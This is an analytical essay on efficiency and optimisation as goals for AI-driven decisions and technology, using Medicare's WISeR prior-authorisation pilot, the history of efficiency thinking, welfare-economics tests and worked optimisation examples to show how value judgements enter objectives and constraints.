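# Efficiency and optimisation as goals when AI makes decisions and develops technology

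## How efficiency became a goal of technology, and what AI changes

The efficiency of a machine or an office is the ratio of the output someone wants to the input someone would rather conserve. Optimisation means choosing, from a set of permitted options, the one that maximises or minimises a stated quantity, called the objective. Engineers, managers and economists have long used both ideas. The two ideas now also guide a growing part of scientific and technical research, as well as automated decision-making, which is the use of software to make, or largely determine, decisions about people or organisations. Neither idea means anything until someone decides what to count, so whether they deserve this role depends partly on who decides and what those people leave out.

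### A Medicare pilot

Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, is a recent example. Its traditional branch has mostly paid for treatment without prior authorisation, the step in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. In June 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). CMS (2025) invited technology companies to use AI and similar tools to speed up prior authorisation and lower spending on treatments that do little good. The pilot began on 1 January 2026 in six states and covers treatments including knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and implanted nerve stimulators. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), each company earns a percentage of the savings that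 CMS attributes to its work.

As one of its reasons, the agency cites an estimate that about 25% of American health spending is waste, meaning it could be cut without harming care or health. By its account, smaller prior authorisation schemes had also done well. Medicare's spending on five kinds of outpatient service fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023, and the agency credits prior authorisation with part of the fall. An evaluation of a scheme for non-emergency ambulance rides found no harm to patients, as measured by emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths.

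The start went badly. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that CMS sent to its contractors between January and March 2026. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the contractor had agreed to decide within three. In Washington state, 16 hospitals told their association that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two. Sources disagree about how much harm followed. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, finds widespread delays and denials of care, and reports of patient harm, in about 1,000 pages of records. She writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that sued to get them. But Hanson thinks the letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed. The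 contractors who replied mostly blamed a rushed launch.

The launch problems may pass, but the payment rule is a more lasting problem because refusing a necessary operation lowers spending, just as refusing a useless one does. CMS has added safeguards against this. A licensed clinician must make every final refusal, poor quality scores cut the company's fee, and the company loses its payment for a case when the patient wins on appeal, though this last rule protects only patients who appeal.

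Whether a process is "faster" also depends on the baseline. CMS promised a quicker process than Medicare's existing prior authorisation, but many of these patients had faced no such step before, so for them even the quickest review adds a delay. Such choices are policy decisions, whatever the software does. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar view on legal grounds. It held that the notice launching WISeR affected the rights and obligations of patients and providers, so CMS had to submit it to Congress as a rule.

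Long before AI, people were already arguing over whether the trouble came from the pursuit of efficiency itself, from poor definitions of output and input, or from a lack of firm limits.

### From waterwheels to a way of life

Efficiency began as a measurement. In 1759 the English engineer John Smeaton published experiments on model waterwheels, comparing the power of the falling water with the work each wheel did. Wheels fed from above were roughly twice as effective as wheels pushed from below. Mill owners had a limited supply of water and wanted work from it, so nobody needed to argue about values.

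Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, applied the same thinking to people. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) he told managers to break a job into its elementary motions, time each with a stopwatch, drop the useless ones, and prescribe the best sequence to every worker. His main example was the loading of pig iron at the Bethlehem steelworks, where by his account a selected labourer went from 12½ tons a day to 47 and earned about 60% more. Historians have doubted the story. Even if it is true, it raises questions that Smeaton's wheels did not. Output nearly quadrupled while pay rose by little more than half, and measuring tons per hour cannot show whether that division was fair or what the labourer thought of having his every motion planned in an office.

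The German sociologist Max Weber had terms for the two sides of that gap. People act with instrumental rationality when they choose means that efficiently reach a given end. They act with value rationality when they act from a conscious belief that the act is right in itself, whether or not it succeeds. A judge who hears out a defendant whose guilt is already plain gains nothing in instrumental terms, but may be doing what value rationality requires. Weber also noticed that means tend to become ends, as when people keep following a procedure after they have forgotten the purpose it once served.

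Max Weber saw instrumental rationality spreading through the modern state in the form of bureaucracy. As Mökander and Schroeder (2024) explain in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, he argued that impersonal rules bring equal treatment and greater efficiency, but also build an "iron cage", a structure that nobody can escape and that reduces individual autonomy. Mökander and Schroeder only partly share his pessimism, and point out that a well-run bureaucracy can leave people freer in their private lives.

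Jacques Ellul, a French philosopher and sociologist, argued in *La Technique* (1954), translated as *The Technological Society*, that "technique" has come to dominate modern society, eliminating choice. By technique he meant all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have arrived at by reason and that have absolute efficiency for their stage of development. These include administration, propaganda and training as well as machines. In his view, once someone has shown that one method is the most efficient, everybody adopts it, and the people who appear to decide are only accepting that result.

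The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues that efficiency alone does not determine which design is chosen. Several designs will usually do a job tolerably well, and which is the most efficient depends on what their makers have to count as a cost. He gives the example of American steamboat boilers, which burst repeatedly in the first half of the nineteenth century. Owners resisted stronger boilers as too expensive until Congress imposed safety rules in 1852, and engineers then improved boilers within those rules. Safety is now part of what people mean by a boiler, so nobody regards a safe boiler as less efficient than a dangerous one.

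Feenberg and Ellul disagree over whether "the most efficient method" means anything before someone has settled the values. Feenberg is surely right on the logic, since efficiency is a ratio and people have to choose what goes on the top and bottom. But a weaker form of Ellul's thesis can still hold. The boilers show that a society can build safety into a design, but doing so took decades of explosions and an act of Congress, against the wishes of the people who were paying for boilers. If change is usually that difficult, most designs will follow the buyer's measure of efficiency, and Ellul's description will be roughly accurate even though he was wrong to call the outcome necessary.

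### What machine learning researchers say they value

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence of what the builders of AI have counted as success. To study influential papers rather than typical ones, the team took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They reasoned that researchers write conference papers to persuade reviewers from their own community, so the text shows what researchers expect that community to reward. The team read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of every paper sentence by sentence and marked each property presented as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature and added other values as they found them. They also graded how far each paper tied its work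 to a need of society and whether it discussed possible harm.

Performance was the most common, appearing in 96% of the 100 papers, followed by generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight per cent mentioned no societal need, and only 4% argued with any rigour that their work met one. One paper discussed negative effects, and another mentioned that there might be some.

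Birhane and colleagues found that authors praised methods that used less data, memory, time or labelling, but only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources. Many offered evidence that an efficient method let them scale up to larger models or datasets. None offered evidence that it let poorly funded groups take part, or that it reduced hardware, data collection or carbon emissions. Birhane and colleagues compare this to the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper, so people use more of it, which offsets part or all of the saving.

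This evidence has limits. Paired readers agreed only moderately on which values a given paper expressed (0.45 on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 1) but well on which values ranked highest (0.80), so the order is more reliable than any single percentage. If a paper on, say, the convergence of an algorithm doesn't mention harm, its author was not necessarily indifferent to it. The sample also ends in 2019, before NeurIPS began to ask authors for statements of broader impact.

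Two larger studies have since examined some of the same questions using automated methods instead of hand coding. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Efficiency stood out in computer architecture and operating systems, while AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. This result ranks efficiency somewhat lower within AI, but Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling and found that it favours values that are easy to spot.

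*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) used a trained classifier to find societal concerns in 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. About 12% of the papers had a main research question about such a concern, with no clear trend over the decade. The share was 8% for teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers, and 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanists. Societal concerns have thus remained a minority interest in technical AI research even as the field's influence has grown.

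### What AI changes

The most obvious differences are speed and scale. CMS cites an estimate that AI could automate 50 to 75% of the manual work in prior authorisation. If a contractor's software misreads a coverage rule, the error can affect every request in a state before anyone has compared two cases, whereas a clerk who makes the same mistake affects only the files that clerk handles.

AI also widens the range of options that can be searched. Mökander and Schroeder distinguish between automating a task, such as calculating a tax return, and optimising the policy behind it. To optimise a policy, an AI system can run large experiments in real time and adjust the rules towards an end that people have set. Software can compare vastly more options than the few dozen ways of lifting iron that Taylor could time, including many that no planner would have thought of. The search also doesn't exclude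 an option that scores well just because any planner would have rejected it on sight.

Automation also removes people who used to soften rules. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats, meaning the teachers, police officers and caseworkers who inevitably use some discretion when they apply general rules to individuals. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022), as reported by Mökander and Schroeder, argues that a citizen who faces a machine no longer depends on the arbitrary will of an official, and that people should welcome this for the same reasons they welcome the rule of law. The argument is strong where officials used their discretion to favour people like themselves, but weak where they used it to notice that a rule had produced an absurd result, since a system without discretion will produce that result every time.

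Mökander and Schroeder also distinguish harms that arise because a system fails, which better engineering or auditing can fix, from harms that arise because it works "too well" as an instrument for a single end. Critics of AI often miss this distinction. The WISeR backlogs are harms of the first kind. If WISeR answered within the hour and enforced every coverage rule to the letter, it would have no backlog, but patients might still object to it.

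Mökander and Schroeder think optimisation forces people to say what they want, because a system needs an explicit goal, which citizens can then debate. Zheng (2026) expects the opposite in *The Gravity of Optimization*. She argues that users question a new tool while it is clumsy but stop once it runs smoothly, so the objectives encoded in it become defaults. Both can be true of the same system, because a goal can be explicit without being public. The broad payment formula for WISeR was public from the start, but the contracts and the providers' complaints came out only after a lawsuit.

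Research is now changing in the same way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the first. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) provides a small outside check. AI agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two cases prove little, but they fit a plausible pattern in which software overtakes people first on work that a test can score, while people still judge which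 results are worth having.

### Three answers

One response is to keep efficiency as the goal but define it better. On this view, WISeR's fault is that its calculation leaves out weeks of waiting and wrongly refused care, which count against efficiency, so it doesn't measure efficiency. This view assumes that everything important can be converted into a common measure and included in the ratio.

Others would keep the objective and add constraints. A constraint is a condition that every permitted option must meet, however well it scores on the objective. WISeR already has one, the rule that only a clinician may refuse a request. Defenders of constraints don't have to assign a numerical value to a patient's claim to a human judgement, but they must say which claims deserve such protection and what stops a company from meeting the condition in form only, by having a clinician sign whatever the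 software proposes.

The most radical proposal is to replace efficiency as the goal with health, a good life, or simply enough of some good. Efficiency would go back to being one means among several, and some technologies that would raise output would not be built. Defenders of this proposal need to explain how to divide a limited budget between two hospitals without reintroducing efficiency under another name.

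## What efficiency means, and whether it is good in itself

Anyone who divides a budget between two hospitals will want to know which uses money more efficiently. But engineers, managers and economists use "efficiency" in several senses, and a change can be efficient in one sense but not in another.

Suppose a benefits office decides 200,000 claims a year, employs 400 people, costs 20 million a year to run and makes no mistakes. It then buys software that decides most claims without a clerk. As people retire, the office leaves 150 posts empty, which saves 6 million a year in wages. The software costs 2 million a year, so running costs fall by 4 million. But the software also wrongly refuses 2,000 claimants a year a benefit of 3,000 each. Those claimants lose 6 million, which stays in the public budget. Taxpayers are therefore 10 million a year better off, and the minister announces an efficiency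 saving of 10 million.

### Three tests of efficiency

A process is technically efficient when existing technology could not produce more output from the same inputs. The office has moved closer to that limit, because the cost of a decision has fallen from 100 to 80. Only 4 million of the minister's 10 million counts towards this gain, since the refused benefits were never a cost of making decisions. Counting only correct decisions as output hardly changes the result. The office now makes 198,000 correct decisions for 16 million, or about 81 each, which is still much cheaper than before.

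Productivity is output per unit of a single input, usually labour. The office used to make 500 decisions a year per employee and now makes 800, so its productivity has risen by 60%. The cost per decision has fallen by only 20%, because the office also pays for software, which the productivity figure leaves out. Effectiveness is how well the office achieves its purpose, whatever the cost. If its purpose is to pay everyone entitled to the benefit, the office has become less effective while becoming more productive and cheaper to run.

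Economists also apply the word to whole markets. In *On the Inefficiencies of Efficiency as the Single-Minded Goal of Antitrust*, Foer (2014) distinguishes productive efficiency (making and distributing goods at the lowest feasible cost), allocative efficiency (putting resources to the uses people value most) and dynamic efficiency (gains from research and innovation). These can conflict, as when a merger cuts costs immediately but removes a rival whose inventions would have mattered more in the long run. Foer suspected that competition lawyers who agreed on efficiency as their goal had not agreed on which kind they wanted.

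Pareto efficiency, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, depends on what happens to each person. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and a situation is Pareto efficient when no such improvement is possible. Few real policies are Pareto improvements. The office's automation is not one, because 2,000 people lose by it. Choi, in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, gives the example of a factory owner who dumps toxic waste in a lake. Banning the dumping would not be a Pareto improvement, however toxic the waste, because it would make the owner worse off. A terrible situation can also be Pareto efficient. If one man owns everything and wants to keep it, nobody else can gain unless he loses.

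The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test around 1940. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement is a change whose winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The taxpayers in the example could give 6 million to the refused claimants and still keep 4 million, so the automation is a Kaldor-Hicks gain of 4 million. If they did pay, it would become a Pareto improvement. Feldman notes in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that economists sometimes call such a change a "potential" Pareto improvement for this reason. Paying the compensation would be hard because the office doesn't know which 2,000 people it wrongly refused.

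The gain of 4 million is the office's saving in running costs. The refused benefits don't change the total, because taxpayers gain whatever the claimants lose. So if the missing money is the only harm, software that makes 2,000 mistakes scores the same on this test as error-free software with the same running costs.

Now suppose the office could spend an extra 500,000 a year on staff who would check every refusal and catch every mistake.

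| Compared with the old office | Software alone | Software with every refusal checked |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | +10 million | +3.5 million |
| Wrongly refused claimants | −6 million | 0 |
| Kaldor-Hicks result | +4 million | +3.5 million |
| Pareto improvement? | No | Yes |
| Result if money counts double for claimants | −2 million | +3.5 million |

The software alone does better on the Kaldor-Hicks test, although only the version with checks leaves nobody worse off. If each wrong refusal causes more than 250 of further harm, such as late fees or the cost of an appeal, the version with checks does better on the Kaldor-Hicks test too.

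The minister compared the software only with the old office and so never faced this choice. Bayern (2011), in *False Efficiency*, finds the same omission in much economic analysis of law. A business that earns $100,000 while causing $95,000 of harm to others is better overall than an idle one, but worse than one that earns $90,000 and harms nobody. A rule that permits any business that earns more than the harm it causes gives the owner a reason to choose the harmful one, because it earns $10,000 more.

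The last row of the table depends on a judgement about how much money matters to different people. So far, money has counted the same whoever holds it. If it counts double for the claimants because they are poorer, their loss rises to 12 million and the software alone produces a net loss of 2 million. It produces a net loss at any weight above about 1.67, which is 10 million divided by 6 million. If the value of an extra unit of money is inversely proportional to income, a common assumption, this happens when the claimants' income is below 60% of the taxpayers'.

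Many economists would rather not set such a weight. Choi explains that they like the Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks tests because these require only each person's preference between two situations, not a comparison of different people's wellbeing. *CBA Generalized* describes a lasting split in the profession. One camp accepts only the Pareto test unless analysts state their value judgements openly, while the other accepts Kaldor-Hicks and cost-benefit analysis. The second camp avoids an explicit weight, but when its analysts add up monetary gains and losses and recommend the option with the highest total, they are in effect using a weight of one.

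### The baseline problem

To apply the Kaldor-Hicks test, an analyst must put a price on what each person gains or loses. Markovits (2015), in *The General Theory of Second Best and Economic-Efficiency Analysis*, defines the efficiency of a choice as the winners' gains minus the losers' losses, both in "equivalent dollars". This measure includes effects that nobody could turn into cash, such as the pleasure the owner of a worthless but beloved swamp takes in cleaner water. He says economists have never assessed a choice by finding its winners and losers, or a random sample of them, and estimating what each gained or lost. People have reasons to exaggerate, and checking their answers would cost too much.

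The price also depends on what people already have. In an example Choi borrows from the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy, two people are lost in a desert with one glass of water, which will save one life. Whoever starts with the glass will not sell it for any sum, so it is efficient for that person to keep it, whichever of the two it is.

The same thing could happen at the benefits office. Suppose a human review of a refusal costs 300. A claimant with 200 in the bank cannot pay 300 for one, so if the office has no duty to provide reviews, providing them looks inefficient. But if the law already gives claimants a review, the same person might want 1,000 to give it up, and abolishing reviews looks inefficient, even though only the legal right has changed.

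Buchanan and Dorf, two American law professors, argue in *A Tale of Two Formalisms* that this problem ruins the whole concept of efficiency. They start from the textbook claim that a market is efficient at the quantity where supply meets demand. But both curves depend on who owns what. If Jane has stolen a million dollars from Calvin, her spending helps determine the efficient quantity of every good she buys, and returning the money would change those quantities. Their harshest example is slavery. Abolition moves quantities away from the efficient level if the baseline is the markets of a slave-holding society, and legalising slavery does the same if the baseline is the markets of a free society. An economist who says that a law "distorts" the market has therefore already decided which other laws to treat as natural.

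In another of their examples, a stricter standard of proof in criminal trials would free eight guilty people for every innocent person it saved from prison. An economist who counts all errors equally will call the stricter standard inefficient. Anyone who thinks it better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to go to prison will disagree, and no further facts about trials can settle the matter.

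Choi answers that the Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks tests need no natural starting point, because they compare two fully described worlds, each with its own laws and property. He accepts the objection against deadweight loss (the value lost when a tax or rule pushes a market away from its undistorted state) and wealth maximisation (which adds up what people would pay for a change or accept to forgo it). But he thinks even these measures can be used for narrow questions where everything else is held fixed. For example, the American road safety agency can weigh the costs and benefits of a device that stops SUVs from rolling over without first deciding whether earlier regulations should have made SUVs so common.

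His reply shows that the concept is coherent, but much of the practical problem remains because cost-benefit analysts work with what people would pay or accept, which is the version he concedes. Choi also acknowledges that a change can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test and that, once the change has happened, reversing it can pass too.

Buchanan, in *We Can Have a Fairer, More Prosperous World*, goes further and denies that even plain waste is inefficient. A colleague had asked him whether it would be inefficient to put the refreshments for their seminar in Room 204, a floor below and probably in another wing. Buchanan said no, since the university might want people to eat less at its expense, or to walk more. But his answer changes the aim. If the organisers want people to eat quickly and get back to the discussion, Room 204 is the worse place, and he gives no reason to doubt that. The article with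 Dorf is more careful and allows that a leaky bucket may simply waste water if nobody benefits from the leak. The baseline problem therefore shows that a claim about efficiency is incomplete until someone states the aims and entitlements behind it, but not that the completed claim is meaningless.

Markovits adds a difficulty that remains even when everyone agrees on the aims. The theory of second best shows that removing one fault from an economy does not necessarily tend to make it more efficient while other faults remain, though economists often assume that it does. Suppose the ideal way to take a corner is to drive at 15 miles an hour and turn the wheel at 40 degrees a second. If the accelerator jams and the car is doing 85, turning the wheel at that rate is almost certainly wrong. In the same way, if clerks habitually overlook a badly drafted rule, software that ends this habit corrects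 the clerks' fault but lets the rule do more harm.

### Means or end

Something has instrumental value when it is worth having for what it brings, and final value when it is worth having for its own sake. The argument that efficiency has only instrumental value goes as follows:

1. Because efficiency is a ratio, a gain in efficiency means more output for the same input, or less input for the same output.
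2. More output is good only if the output is worth having, and saving an input is good only if someone has a better use for it.
3. So whatever value efficiency has comes from the value of the output and of the saved input.

Doing a bad thing efficiently is therefore no better than doing it wastefully, and is often worse. A gang that automates its extortion can rob more people in an hour. If the gang's efficient computers save electricity, that saving is good only because other people can use the electricity.

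The second step is the easiest to dispute. People do seem to admire economy for its own sake, in a short proof or a bridge with no excess steel. This may be a final value, but it is an aesthetic one, and hardly anyone would refuse 2,000 people their benefits for the sake of elegance. Markovits, who uses the concept in his work, denies that gains in economic efficiency are morally valuable in themselves. He sometimes writes "allocative efficiency" just to remind readers that he is using a technical term.

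Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, once took the other side. In the 1970s he proposed that judges should aim to maximise society's wealth, meaning the value of everything in it as measured by what people are willing and able to pay. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked the proposal in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980) with two versions of a story about a book. In one, Derek would sell his book for $2 and Amartya would pay $3 for it. An official takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, paying Derek nothing, and society is now a dollar wealthier. Dworkin asked whether society had become better in any respect, even one outweighed by the wrong to Derek, and he thought it had not. In the other version the gain is also a dollar, but Derek is poor and ill and would sell the book, one of his few comforts, only to buy medicine, while Amartya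 is rich and will probably never read it.

An ordinary sale at $2.50 would leave both men better off. It would raise society's wealth by a dollar, just as the seizure does, so the increase in wealth cannot be what makes the sale better. A defender of Posner could say that a rule allowing such seizures would soon make everyone poorer, because nobody would look after property that officials might take. That is probably true, but the defender would then be valuing wealth as a means, for its consequences for people.

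In *The Value of Wealth*, Posner (1980) answered Dworkin and another critic, Anthony Kronman. By 1995, as Choi recounts, he had conceded that maximising wealth is only a practical means to people's welfare. Cost-benefit analysis can survive this concession, but its users must then accept an objection they could otherwise have dismissed, that the measure fails when a policy raises total wealth but makes people's lives worse.

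In *Equality and Efficiency*, the economist Arthur Okun (1975) weighed efficiency against equality without giving either absolute priority. He compared redistribution to carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. Some of the money is lost to administrative costs, and some because taxes and benefits can weaken the incentive to work. Okun asked readers how much leakage they would accept. The Incidental Economist's *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment* reprints his figures from 1974, when the poorest fifth of American families had an average after-tax income of about $5,000 a year. A $4,000 tax on each family in the richest twentieth could give each family in the poorest fifth $1,000 if nothing leaked, since the poorest fifth contained four times as many families.

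Okun would have stopped when 60% leaked away. He was willing to take a dollar from a rich family to deliver 40 cents to a poor one, so he valued a poor family's dollar at about two and a half times a rich family's. At that weight, the refused claimants' 6 million counts as 15 million, and the office's software fails by a wide margin. Most taxpayers are less rich than Okun's top twentieth, so the right weight for the office would be lower, but the software would still fail at any weight above 1.67.

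Economists still argue about how much is lost when money is redistributed from rich to poor. *The Big Tradeoff averted* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2024) treats some conflict between efficiency and equality as more or less inevitable but proposes five ways to advance both. Markovits thinks that taxing the better-off to reduce poverty would probably make the economy more efficient. If he is right, a society could often have more of both, and Okun's question would not arise in those cases.

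### What waste costs

Something can matter a great deal even if it is valuable only as a means. A lifebelt is only a means to staying alive, but hiding one from a drowning man is still a terrible thing to do. The best case for efficiency is that it has this kind of value. Suppose a hospital has 30 million a year for an operation that could cost 10,000 but costs 12,000 because of poor organisation. It treats 2,500 patients instead of 3,000. The other 500 are easy to overlook because no one decided to refuse them, but they are as ill as if someone had. Wasting people's time also harms them. A claimant who spends four hours on a form that could have taken one loses three hours of life, and nobody else benefits.

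This reasoning also counts against people who would keep the benefits office as it was. With checks on every refusal, the software would save 3.5 million a year without refusing anyone who qualifies. That is enough to pay the benefit to more than 1,100 other people. Anyone who wants the clerks to keep doing work that software could do equally well has to explain why those people should go without the benefit. The argument assumes that the savings go to them. If the finance ministry cuts the office's budget by the same amount, the poor gain nothing, and the case for the software depends on what the ministry does with the money.

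The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath gives efficiency a still larger moral role. Heath (2014) argues in *Morality, competition, and the firm* that Pareto efficiency is the moral point of markets. Society lets firms compete for profit because competition, when it works properly, leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. As Steinberg (2017) explains in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, Heath therefore wants managers to avoid strategies for profit that perfect competition would have ruled out. These include polluting a river for free and deceiving customers who cannot judge a product. Efficiency is then a reason to restrain companies, although critics often blame it for their worst behaviour. An insurer that raised its profits by refusing useful treatment to patients who could not tell that they needed it would violate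 Heath's ethics, even though it had cut spending.

Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, object that markets can cause serious harm even under perfect competition, when their results are Pareto efficient. The definition allows this, since a person with nothing to sell may starve in a Pareto-efficient economy. They also argue that in real markets Heath's approach demands too much of managers if it keeps efficiency as the goal, and too little if it doesn't. Markovits's point about the jammed accelerator makes this difficulty worse, because a firm that behaves as if competition were perfect, while its rivals do not, may bring the economy no closer to efficiency.

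The idea that efficiency is good in itself also gets less support from Heath's view than it might seem. *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach* (2019) describes him as justifying markets by their success in satisfying consumers' preferences. On that account, efficient markets are good because people get more of what they want.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for all of these tests. People who say that waste leads to deaths mean technical efficiency in work that is worth doing. Heath means Pareto efficiency. Posner meant something close to Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, measured by what people can pay, and Okun meant the total output of a market economy. Buchanan, Dorf and Dworkin direct their main arguments against measures based on money and markets. Those arguments do not weaken the hospital's reason for cutting its costs, which is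 its 500 untreated patients.

The minister's announcement treats two of these senses as one. Four million of the saving comes from labour that the office no longer needs, and the argument about waste supports counting that as a gain. The other 6 million is money to which 2,000 claimants are legally entitled. The minister could call that part a gain only by showing that taxpayers have a better use for the money than the claimants do.

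## What an optimiser has to be told

The minister compared two ways of running one office, but optimisation software may compare millions of options. Nobody can inspect that many by hand, so people have to specify what they want in numbers before the search begins.

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, give the standard form of such a problem:

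maximise f(x)

subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0

Here x is the decision, written as one or more numbers, and f is the objective. A problem can have any number of constraints, represented here by g and h.

### Ten buses

Suppose a city has ten buses and two districts. A bus carries 100 riders a day in the dense district and 40 in the sparse one. If d and s are the numbers of buses in each, the city's problem is to maximise 100d + 40s, subject to d + s = 10. The solution is to put all ten buses in the dense district, which leaves people in the sparse district with no service.

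The council may think this is wrong. It can require at least three buses in the sparse district, which in the standard form is 3 − s ≤ 0. Or it can leave the constraints as they are and give riders in the sparse district more weight.

| Instruction | Dense district | Sparse district | Riders a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise riders | 10 buses | 0 buses | 1,000 |
| Same, with at least three buses in the sparse district | 7 | 3 | 820 |
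| Count sparse riders double | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Count sparse riders triple | 0 | 10 | 400 |

Doubling the weight makes a bus in the sparse district worth 80, still less than 100, so nothing changes. Tripling it makes the bus worth 120, and every bus moves. The constraint and the weight both reflect the council's concern for the sparse district, but they lead to very different timetables. No weight singles out the split of seven and three. Below 2.5 all the buses go to the dense district, above 2.5 they all go to the sparse one, and at exactly 2.5 every split scores the same. The council could get a mixture by making each extra bus in a district count for less than the one before, which is also more realistic. It would then have to decide how quickly the value falls.

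Value judgements enter every part of this small problem. The decision variables limit the city to choosing where its buses go, so the optimiser cannot consider a shared taxi for the sparse district. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a regulator's fine, which a model may treat as a single sum of money, leaving out the officials and deliberation that produce fines in practice.

The objective counts riders, though the council could have counted miles travelled or people who can reach a hospital. *Optimisation and ethics* (Ben Ytzhak, 2025) notes that even a satnav's "best route" might be the fastest, the shortest or the cheapest. It might also be a slower one that keeps traffic away from schools.

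Someone chose the limit of ten buses when setting the budget. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that constraints usually affect the outcome more than any optimisation within them. Medical knowledge and regulation, for example, shape a doctor's practice more than the doctor's own decisions do. In the city, reserving three buses for the sparse district means 180 fewer riders a day, and adding two buses to the fleet would more than make up for that. So whoever fixed the fleet at ten may have affected the outcome more than the councillors who argued over how to split it.

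The measurements involve choices too. The figure of 40 riders comes from the present service. If buses now run every two hours, the figure reflects the poor timetable as well as people's need to travel.

### Six neglected problems

Laufer and colleagues worry that optimisation looks objective and complete, so people stop checking what went into it. They describe six problems that people then overlook, though they don't think optimisation always goes wrong.

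The most obvious mistake is to misspecify values, either by omitting one or by putting it in the wrong place. A shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions. Nobody can tell from the model alone whether the company overlooked the conditions or ignored them on purpose. Ben Ytzhak reports that a stapler company was surprised to find that its pricing software charged more in poor neighbourhoods. The software set prices according to the competing products in each shop, and shops in poor areas had none.

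A value can also get too little weight as a constraint or too much as an objective. If a developer must include a certain number of rent-stabilised flats, the most profitable building will usually contain exactly that number. If a car company's only objective were safety, it would keep its cars parked, because driving always carries some risk.

The choice between the two roles matters most when circumstances change. Laufer and colleagues compare private bus companies, which maximise profit while meeting a minimum level of service in poor areas, with a public agency that maximises access within a budget. In the ten-bus example, one councillor wants to maximise total riders with at least three buses in the sparse district. Another wants to maximise riders in the sparse district while keeping the total at 820 or more. Both rules put seven buses in the dense district and three in the sparse one.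 If the city buys an eleventh bus, it goes to the dense district under the first rule, for a total of 920 riders, and to the sparse district under the second, for a total of 860.

Modellers can also make the mistake of treating linked decisions as separate. A transport authority might decide how many lanes to reserve for shared cars, and only then set the toll. But the toll changes how many people drive, and so how useful the reserved lanes are. A similar problem arises when a decision is repeated. PredPol, a predictive policing program, learned from historical crime data, and later studies explained how such software can create a runaway feedback loop. The software sends police where they recorded crime before, they record more crime there, and it uses those new records to send them back.

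Another mistake is to treat an organisation as one person with one goal. A board without union members may decide that the best use of the year's earnings is to pay dividends, while a board with union members might put more into wages. Either board may leave people outside the company, such as those who live downstream from its factory, out of its calculation.

Measurement error is a particular problem for an optimiser because the options that score highest are often the ones that were overestimated. The economist Harry Markowitz devised a method for choosing the mix of investments with the best expected return for a given risk. Practitioners found that it did worse than human judgement, and even worse than dividing the money equally. The assets with the highest estimated returns tended to be those with the largest errors in their estimates. Suppose a hundred funds are equally good and an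 analyst's estimates are each off by a random amount. The errors may cancel on average, but software that picks the highest estimate will choose the fund that the analyst overestimated most. This happens even when the analyst measures the right thing, and using a proxy adds further problems.

Solving the problem can also introduce errors. Programmers often solve a relaxation, an easier version of the problem with some conditions loosened. In the second councillor's problem with eleven buses, they might allow fractions of a bus, which gives 4⅔ buses for the sparse district. Rounding up to five leaves 800 riders in total, below the minimum of 820. Programmers also use approximation algorithms, which guarantee a result within some factor of the best one. If that factor is one half and nobody reports it, a city that could carry 1,000 riders may adopt a plan that carries 500 and think it close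 to ideal.

Calling a decision "optimal" does not justify it, though people use the word as if it did. Any decision is optimal under some objective. The worst plan for maximising a quantity, for example, is the optimal plan for minimising it. Kloumann and Tygert give the extreme case, a function that equals 1 for whatever actually happens and 0 for everything else. Whatever a city does maximises this function, so the function cannot help it plan a bus route.

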